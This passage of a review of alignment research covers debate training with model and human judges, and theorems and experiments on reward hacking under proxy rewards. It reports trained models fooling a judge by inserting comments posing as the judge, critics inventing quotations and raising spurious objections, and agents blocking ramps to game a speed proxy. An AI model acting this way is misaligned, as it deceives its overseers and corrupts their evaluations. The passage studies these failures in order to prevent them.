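| Judge alone | 72.6% | Fell steadily |
| Debate | 74.7% | Stayed stable for much longer |
| True answers | 77.3% | No judge |

Debate closed about 45 percent of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with true answers. The gain is only about 2 percentage points, based on four debate runs, three runs with the judge alone and one with true answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9 percent, but they note that this estimate is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at one problem as independent.

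The results after the peak matter more, because a developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training then. Past the peak, accuracy fell with the judge alone, even as reward kept rising, but stayed near its peak with debate.

Kenton and colleagues measured the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of these and 6 of the 30 wrong ones. The coefficient and the average reward are then both 0.69. If Alice learns to write wrong solutions so persuasively that the judge accepts 24 of them, the coefficient falls to 0.14 while the average reward rises to 0.87. This is reward hacking, and it happens because the judge's verdict is a flawed proxy for correctness.

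Without an opponent, Alice learned crude tricks, inserting comments written as if they came from the judge or Bob. She did this in about 90 percent of her solutions by 30 percent of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60 percent. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With Bob present, Alice did not use these tricks, though she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

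Such tricks also carry over easily to new problems. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of the data, the model that learned from true answers did much worse on new problems than on its training problems. The gap in reward was smaller for the model that learned from the judge. They suggest this is because a judge makes the same mistakes on many questions, while a mathematical skill applies to only some. A model might therefore learn a general habit of fooling the judge from a few problems where it can do so.

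### A critic that also cheats

Bob also learned tricks. Early in training he often conceded that a solution was correct. Later he almost never did, even when prompted to confirm correct solutions, because he earned more reward by attacking them. Some of his objections identified steps that Alice had skipped, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem.

In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of critiques, Bob wrote more and more and won almost every debate, and Alice's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues prevented this with limits of 50, 100 or 150 words, enforced by a penalty. They think critics will exploit the judge by default unless something restricts them. A limit can also rule out valid critiques, since a subtle error can take more than 150 words to explain.

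In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton defend the use of a critic, Bob, who sometimes lies. At deployment, the developer keeps only Alice's first answer and discards the rest of the debate, so Bob's honesty matters only through its effect on Alice. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a defence attorney, who makes the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty.

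The defence works only while Bob's attacks hurt wrong answers more than right ones. Suppose the judge accepts 80 percent of correct solutions and 40 percent of wrong ones. If Bob's bluster lowers these figures to 50 and 10 percent, being right still raises Alice's chance of acceptance by 40 percentage points. If he wins every debate, both figures are zero and she gains nothing by being right. That may be what happened in the runs without word limits.

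The same reasoning could explain a concurrent experiment that Kenton and colleagues compare with their own. In that experiment, researchers trained a Qwen model on an easier set of mathematics problems, also with a weaker judge. The model's solutions became more accurate, but its critic learned to raise spurious objections, and exploitation of the judge got worse during training. The Qwen model could already solve most of the problems, which Kenton and colleagues think is why the researchers limited its private reasoning to 768 tokens. It is unclear whether the different outcome comes from the task, the models or the restrictions on the critic.

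Kenton and colleagues also tested a weaker judge, with its private reasoning turned off and its reply limited to fewer than 50 words. Alice quickly learned to fool this judge when there was no critic. Bob's critique slowed the decline in the judge's reliability, and letting Alice answer the critique slowed it further. With this third turn, the weaker judge was nearly as accurate as the normal judge was with two turns. The third turn made no difference with the normal judge. Rebuttals may therefore be useful in training, even though they added nothing to Elasky and colleagues' verdicts. But Bob invented quotations, and Alice replied with accusations in capital letters.

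In another test, Alice was prompted to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction and she was about as accurate as usual. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test because an instruction in a prompt is easier to override than a learned goal.

Training Bob with the true answers gave a less encouraging result. He learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones fairly well when that was his only task, but improved slowly when his reward depended on the judge reaching the right verdict. Debate relies on lies being easier to refute than to tell, but here a critic who could recognise a wrong answer often couldn't convince the judge that it was wrong.

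### Whether the critic needs training

The original case for debate assumes that both sides improve together. Kenton and colleagues support this with preliminary runs in which the critic, Bob, was a fixed model. These runs did no better than training with no critic, so the team concluded that training the critic is essential.

The research group Arcadia Alignment got a different result in 2026 by simulating training without changing any model. For each of 28 problems in programming, puzzles and formal proofs, it generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. It calculated how accurate a debater would be if it always submitted the solution the judge scored highest out of, say, ten random ones. The same method can strengthen the critic by picking the critique that lowers the solution's score the most.

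Without a critic, selecting the answers the judge preferred lowered accuracy on the programming problems. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect. Replacing that critic with one that chose the most damaging of ten critiques made no measurable difference on any of the three tasks.

One possible reason for the disagreement is that selection can find only behaviour that the untrained model already shows occasionally. During training, a model can develop a trick and repeat it in nearly every answer, as Alice did by impersonating the judge, and a fixed critic may not expose it. Arcadia Alignment also calls its evidence inconclusive, because the sampling error was too large to detect a small benefit. If a fixed critic were enough, training would be simpler and would not produce critics that cheat.

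### People as judges

The judges in the earlier experiments were all models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) reported on 507 people in five conditions. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the participants started with a false general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft never existed. Each participant chose between two specific statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

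The table compares people with models that received no instructions about what to believe. Each figure is the share of correct choices.

| Judge | Before | After debate | Significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | No |
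| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

People in the consultancy condition went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, while those who read debates improved to 57.6 percent. The group sizes, inferred from the percentages, were 80 for consultancy and 92 for debate, so the final difference of about 9 points could easily be chance. The debate score is also not clearly better than guessing between two options. A separate group that read debates before discussing them improved from 52.0 to 63.0 percent, but this was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

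Participants who read debates were right more often when they were confident. Those who afterwards rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100 were right 75 percent of the time, but they made up only 28 percent of the total. When several people's votes were combined and weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debate to 65.3 percent after it.

The paper's title overstates the contrast with models. One model improved significantly, and most started with so much knowledge of the subject that they had little room to improve. To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold a true or a false general belief. Under these instructions, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 50.3 to 60.1 percent and GPT-4o's from 53.8 to 60.9 percent. Claude Sonnet 4's score barely changed overall, and the score of its copies with false beliefs fell from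 13.1 to 8.1 percent. The instructions told models both to stay loyal to the belief and to be open to good arguments, so a model that didn't change its answer may just have been following the first part.

Panels of seven model judges were not significantly more accurate than panels of three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on an answer, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 percent, because judges in the minority tended to adopt the majority's answer whether or not their own was right. Discussion did improve the accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from five models, from 58.3 to 64.3 percent. These judges also had different personas, so it is unclear which kind of diversity mattered.

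### Models standing in for human judges

Brown-Cohen and Kenton see little alternative to model judges, because a single attempt at a task can run to millions of tokens and training needs verdicts on huge numbers of attempts. They expect today's models to judge the next generation, while people design the rules of the debate and audit the results. The model judge is then a proxy for a human judge, used inside a debate that is itself a proxy. Irving and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement, with judge models trained on human verdicts.

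No experiment described here measured how often a model and a person reach the same verdict after the same debate, which is the second limit that Buhl and colleagues require. Carro and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate. GPT-5.2 was right after 90.4 percent of debates, and people were right after 57.6 percent. When there are two options, two judges must disagree at least as often as their accuracies differ, so on comparable debates GPT-5.2 and people would disagree at least about 33 percent of the time.

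On these questions that is a point in the model's favour, because the ideal is what a person would conclude after unlimited scrutiny. A judge that knows more may be closer to that ideal than a person who has read only a few hundred words. But researchers can check this only because the questions have known answers. Whether a contract is fair has no known answer to check against, so if the model and the person disagree, either could be wrong.

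A judge's accuracy before training is also a poor guide to its accuracy afterwards. In Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic, the judge never changed, but its reliability fell because Alice learned to write the solutions it judged badly. A developer who measured the gap between the model and human judges on ordinary debates would therefore probably underestimate it. The developer would have to use debates from trained debaters and repeat the measurement as training went on.

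The weaknesses of models and people also differ. A person is unlikely to believe that a sentence in Alice's solution came from the judge, but might be swayed by an appeal to prejudice. Kenton and colleagues used eight votes from the same model, which averages out random variation in its verdicts but not its systematic mistakes. Carro and colleagues' results suggest that a panel of different models might do better, though they tested this only with discussion and not as a reward for training. Kenton and colleagues add that their judge and debaters had similar training, so a much larger gap between them could cause other kinds of failure.

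### Protocols that remain untested

The debates in all these experiments are simpler than those in the theorems. The critic attacks a complete solution, and no debater has to break a claim into smaller claims and continue with one of them. The experiments therefore can't show whether trained debaters would use obfuscated arguments or whether the protocols designed to prevent them succeed.

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports the only attempt so far to train models on prover-estimator debate, in which the prover breaks claims down and the estimator assigns probabilities to the parts. The experiments used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and questions about long stories. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether subclaims were true. The estimator learned from these labels after every round of debates, and the prover was trained by reinforcement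 learning after every fifth round.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 percent. The prover's average reward was negative, and it remained almost identical to the model it started from. In a sample debate with the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator gave nearly all of them a probability close to 0.5.

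Guan and Hou conclude that the protocol's incentives don't translate into something models can learn by gradient-based training. Their experiment shows only training error in small models, because the prover hardly changed and so never responded to the incentives. It gives little evidence about what stronger models would learn. The debates were also shallow and did not test for obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou recommend first training the estimator until its probabilities are reliable, then testing the pair on deep arguments with hidden flaws.

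No one seems to have tried the other protocols with language models. These include doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice writes out the whole argument and a person checks one step, and the newer protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether real language models would show the savings predicted for debates in which a judge needs to read only a few bits.

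## General results on optimising a proxy

Some results about proxies apply regardless of which objective the proxy replaces. Most assume an MDP with two reward functions, a true one and a proxy, and describe how the true reward changes as training raises the proxy reward. These results concern approximation error if the true reward represents the ideal objective, and also cover specification error if it represents what people want.

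### Unhackable proxies

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. In its example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because any plan with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more of those two rooms, which makes up for the 1 it could lose by skipping the kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more to the owner.

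Even the two-room proxy becomes hackable once the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 90 percent of the time. Its expected proxy reward is 0.9 and its expected true reward is 1.9. If it switches to always cleaning the attic and never the kitchen, the proxy reward rises to 1 and the true reward falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every finite MDP where policies can include randomness, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does or gives them all the same score. The argument is simplest for an agent that can pick one of two policies at random and stick with it. If an unhackable proxy does distinguish between policies, some policy is best by both rewards and another is worst by both. Suppose a third policy earns as much proxy reward as picking the best policy 30 percent of the time and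 the worst otherwise, but as much true reward as picking the best 50 percent of the time. Switching from the third policy to picking the best 40 percent of the time would then raise the proxy reward and lower the true one, which cannot happen with an unhackable proxy. Every policy must therefore be equivalent to the same mixture of best and worst under both rewards, so the two rankings are identical.

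Considering only nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't help, because a little randomness is enough for the proof. But if the agent has to choose from a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

The definition is very strict. A reward for washing dishes is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, although no dishwashing robot will find that policy during training. The theorem rules out a complete guarantee against reward hacking, but it doesn't show how often training leads to it.

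### Omitting a feature or rewarding a means

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) gives conditions under which optimising a proxy is certain to cause harm. In its model, people value several attributes of the world, the proxy includes only some of them, and the agent can shift resources from one attribute to another. If the agent keeps raising the proxy until the state of the world settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. The result assumes diminishing returns and rising opportunity costs.

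Suppose a robot divides 12 hours among three rooms, and each room is worth the base-2 logarithm of the hours it gets. An even split has a total value of 6. If the proxy omits the kitchen, the robot gives the kitchen the minimum time allowed and the other two rooms almost six hours each. The total value is then −0.7 if the minimum is one minute, and −6.6 if it is one second. The further the omitted attribute can fall, the worse the outcome can get. For a robot with an AUP penalty, the worker's glasses in the factory example are an omitted attribute of this kind.

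A proxy can also fail by rewarding something besides the real goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that give a small reward for an instrumental goal, which is useful only as a step towards the real one. Suppose the real goal gives a reward of 1,000, but the agent needs 100,000 steps between visits, for an average of 0.01 per step. If the proxy also gives 50 per step for staying at the instrumental goal, the agent stays there forever. Du and colleagues' copilot failed similarly when it hovered instead of landing.

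### The geometry of Goodhart's law

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why optimising a proxy often raises the true reward before lowering it. The paper describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, giving later visits less weight. These frequencies are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat sides. Expected reward is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for taking that action in that state, so for each reward function there is one direction in which expected reward rises fastest.

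Training starts inside the solid and moves in the proxy's direction. If that direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, both rewards rise at first. Training then reaches a wall and has to turn to follow it. If the new direction is more than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true reward falls while the proxy reward keeps rising.

This suggests stopping training once the proxy reward's rate of increase per unit of distance falls below sin θ times its maximum, where θ is the largest possible angle between the two rewards. The designer can measure this rate without seeing the true reward. Suppose the designer knows that the angle is at most 30 degrees, which puts the threshold at 50 percent of the maximum. After a turn of 50 degrees, the rate is 64 percent of its maximum and training is at most 80 degrees off the true direction, so the true reward still rises. After a turn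 of 70 degrees, the rate is 34 percent and training could be 100 degrees off, so the true reward could fall.

Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 tests in small simulated worlds with randomly generated rewards, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 percent of them. That figure depends on how they generated the rewards, so it isn't an estimate of how often a carefully designed proxy would fail. Stopping early prevented every fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 percent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It lost this much because the stopping rule is designed for the worst case. After the 70-degree turn, training might be only 40 degrees off the true direction, and stopping would then give up a real gain. The rule also requires a correct limit on the angle, and finding one may take expert judgements of the true reward.

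### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

An angle between reward functions weights every state equally, including states that almost no policy would visit. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, instead compare the proxy and true rewards under a base policy, such as ordinary human driving or a language model before RLHF. They call a proxy r-correlated if it has correlation r > 0 with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

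One example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward is higher when journeys take less time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, journey times fall as average speed rises. But cars trained on the proxy learned to block the on-ramps, which let traffic on the motorway flow freely while the cars on the ramps never moved.

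A simplified version with one decision shows how this can happen. A self-driving car at an on-ramp has three options:

| Option | Frequency under base policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge slowly | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Merge smoothly | 49% | 1 | 1 |
| Block the ramp | 1% | 2 | −1 |

The base policy averages 0.51 on the proxy and 0.48 on the true reward, and the correlation between the two rewards is 0.83. The policy that maximises the proxy always blocks the ramp, which earns a proxy reward of 2 and a true reward of −1.

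Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound that shows how far a policy can safely move away from the base policy:

true gain ≥ (1/r) [ proxy gain − √((1 − r²) χ²) ]

Both gains are relative to the base policy, measured in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence χ² measures how much the policy's visits have changed:

χ² = Σ (new frequency − base frequency)² / base frequency

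The sum is over all state-action pairs, and the new policy may use only pairs that the base policy sometimes visits.

To prove the bound, Laidlaw and colleagues split the proxy into r times the true reward and a remainder, with both rewards measured in standard deviations from their averages under the base policy. Under that policy, the remainder has an average of zero and a variance of 1 − r². A new policy can raise the remainder's average only by changing how often it visits each state-action pair. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the increase is at most √((1 − r²)χ²). Any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward. The bound uses chi-squared divergence because the inequality produces that measure of the change in visits.

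If the car always blocks the ramp, χ² is 99 and the true reward falls by 1.48, within the bound's maximum loss of 1.62. If the car always merges smoothly, χ² is 1.04 and the true reward rises by 0.52, above the bound's guaranteed gain of 0.24.

For training, Laidlaw and colleagues subtract λ√χ² from the proxy reward, where λ is the proxy's standard deviation multiplied by √(1 − r²). In the example, λ is about 0.29. The best policy under this penalty merges smoothly 94 percent of the time and blocks the ramp 6 percent, which gives it a true reward of 0.89. It blocks the ramp more often than the base policy did but does much better overall.

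The guarantee depends on knowing r, and rare failures make r easy to overestimate. A designer who checked 100 merges would have a 37 percent chance of seeing no blocked ramp. In that case, the two rewards would agree perfectly in the sample, λ would be zero, and training would lead the car to block the ramp every time.

Even with the correct r, the bound may guarantee no improvement. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where some policy improves both rewards but the bound never rises above zero. The largest gain the bound can guarantee grows with r, despite the factor 1/r, from 0.27 × √χ² when r is 0.5 to 0.63 × √χ² when r is 0.9.

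### Chi-squared and state visits

RLHF usually penalises a different quantity, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's actions, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each action is than under the base policy. If the base policy blocks the ramp once in a million merges and the new policy always does, the KL divergence is only 13.8, while √χ² is about 1,000. A large enough proxy reward could therefore outweigh a KL penalty and lead a language model to write nonsense that its base version almost never produced.

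The KL penalty in RLHF also compares the probabilities of actions, not how often the policy reaches each state. Over many steps, small changes in action probabilities can greatly change how often those states are reached. A policy with a 0.1 percent chance per step of an irreversible mistake has a 39 percent chance of making one within 500 steps. Raising the chance per step by 0.9 percentage points, to 1 percent, raises the chance within 500 steps to 99 percent. In a simulation of diabetes care, giving slightly less insulin at each step pushed glucose far outside the healthy range.

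Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a broad family of penalties based only on action probabilities, including KL and chi-squared, can't guarantee an improvement in true reward. For a chatbot that gives a single response to each prompt, these penalties are equivalent to ones based on how often each state-action pair occurs. The two kinds differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations.

The experiments covered traffic, a pandemic simulation in which the proxy ignored political costs, diabetes care, and a grid where a robot waters tomatoes but can stand in a sprinkler that makes every plant look watered. In a fifth test, a small reward model served as the proxy for a chatbot and a larger one as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

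| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL on state-action visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| Chi-squared on state-action visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |
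| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 | – |

Every policy trained without a penalty did much worse than the base policy. With the chi-squared penalty on visits, training closed about 85 percent of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward in the traffic and glucose tasks, but only 11 percent in the pandemic task. In the tomato grid, training with the penalty beat training on the true reward, so training on the true reward must have had some error.

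The evidence for penalising visits is stronger than the evidence for chi-squared. In the glucose and pandemic simulations, penalties on actions hardly improved on the base policy. In the chatbot test, chi-squared beat KL by 0.13, which is less than the variation between KL runs.

For each penalty, Laidlaw and colleagues report the weight that gave the highest true reward, but a designer who can't measure that reward can't choose the weight this way. The researchers also estimate the divergence with a neural network, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the trained policies. The chatbot's "true" reward was itself a proxy, and they didn't train on it directly because they had found that strong enough optimisation could hack it too.

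### The cost of agreeing on objectives

A designer might try to avoid these problems by giving the AI system a complete account of what people want. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026, first posted in 2025), Nayebi asks how much communication that would take. In his model, N agents, some human and some AI, start with different beliefs and private information and exchange messages about M objectives. They agree when, with high probability, any two agents' estimates of every objective differ by at most ε. The agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and never lie.

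Even then, Nayebi proves that in the worst case they must exchange a number of bits at least proportional to

M × N² × log(1/ε)

If the unstated constant is 1, five agents with 10 objectives and a tolerance of one in a thousand need about 2,500 bits. Doubling the number of objectives doubles the number of bits, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it.

This bound alone doesn't make broad values intractable. Two agents with a million objectives would need about 40 million bits, or 5 megabytes. The requirement becomes prohibitive only if there are astronomically many objectives, for example if people need a separate one for every possible state of a complex world.

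The number of states D matters more in Nayebi's other bounds. If each message can change beliefs only gradually, and the agents reach agreement by first establishing a common prior, log(1/ε) becomes Dν + log(1/ε), where ν measures how far apart their priors were. With a million states and a ν of 0.1, the five agents need about 25 million bits instead of 2,500. Agents with limited computing power may have to estimate one another's beliefs from samples. If their priors differ only about a one-in-a-million event, they may need on the order of a million samples to detect the difference.

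Nayebi's theorems concern disagreement between agents, though he concludes that reward hacking is inevitable in large state spaces. A rare disagreement leads to reward hacking only if optimisation steers the system towards the states where it occurs. Agreement isn't enough for safety, since all the agents could agree on a mistaken estimate.

Because the resources needed for alignment grow with both the number of objectives (M) and the number of states (D), Nayebi recommends using a short list of objectives that most people accept and carefully checking the states where mistakes would be most harmful. His ranked objectives for a corrigible agent are one such list.

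By contrast, Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that a reward for one narrow task is almost certain to be hackable if the true reward reflects everything people value. Narrow objectives are easier to agree on but easier to hack than broad ones, which may take too much work to specify. Early stopping and penalties on changes in state visits partly help, because they limit how far training optimises a narrow objective. A strict ranking of objectives can also help if those at the top cover the worst harms.

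### Four kinds of assurance

The four ideals differ in the best assurance that any of their proxies has:

| Ideal | Assurance | What it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal assistant | Approximation ratio | About 63% of the best fixed pair's reward in repeated one-step games | Tasks with many steps, and people who don't follow the algorithm |
| Full empowerment | One-sided bound | A minimum for the person's true empowerment | Which option gives the most empowerment |
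| Verdict after unlimited scrutiny | Guarantee under a stated condition | A strategy of answering correctly does best if honest arguments are stable | Unstable arguments, and whether training finds good debaters |
| Total impact | Empirical comparison only | Fewer side effects in small simulated worlds | Damage that the auxiliary rewards don't register |

The proxies that work best in practice often have weaker assurances than the ones in the table. The evidence for AssistanceZero, the variance proxy for empowerment and debates before a model judge is all experimental. Overman and Bayati's adjustable penalty has a guarantee under stated conditions, but it covers only measured harm, not total impact.

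An approximation ratio limits only the total loss, so it is not necessarily the strongest of the four guarantees. An assistant that earns 63 percent of the best possible reward might be slightly unhelpful every time, or excellent most of the time and disastrous otherwise. If some mistakes are irreversible, a conditional guarantee that rules them out could be more useful.

The correlation bound could in principle give impact measures a conditional guarantee. SafeLife would suit a test of this because it scores side effects separately from the task. A researcher could run a cautious base policy, measure how well AUP's penalised reward correlates with a true reward that includes those side effects, and then penalise changes from that policy's state visits.

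### Where the theorems do not apply

The results on unhackability, geometry and correlation all assume that expected reward is a sum of visit frequencies multiplied by fixed rewards. Empowerment doesn't have this form. Suppose a person has two buttons and a robot controls two doors. Under one robot policy, the left button opens the left door and the right button opens the right door. Under another, the buttons are swapped. Each policy gives the person 1 bit of empowerment. If the robot instead picks one of the two policies with equal probability on every press, each door is equally likely to open whichever button the person presses, so empowerment is zero. If empowerment were a sum of the assumed form, the mixture would score the average of the two policies, which is 1 bit.

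Impact measures fit the assumption more easily. With a stepwise baseline and fixed Q-values, AUP's penalty depends only on the current state and action. With the inaction baseline, the state must also include the hypothetical world used for comparison.

In an assistance game, the proxy is often the human model. A wrong human model changes the predicted consequences of the assistant's actions, not the reward for them. The theorems compare two rewards in the same environment, so they don't cover this error. The true goal is also hidden from the assistant, whose policy depends on its history of observations. Treating each history as a state would turn the problem back into an MDP, but one with far too many states to measure how often a policy visits each of them.

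Debate violates the assumption that the proxy is fixed. Alice's reward for a solution depends on how Bob attacks it, and Bob changes during training, so a correlation measured before training is weak evidence about the reward Alice will face later. Wang and colleagues describe a similar problem when developers update a reward model alongside the system it scores. The two can converge on shared blind spots, which a theorem about one fixed proxy can't rule out.
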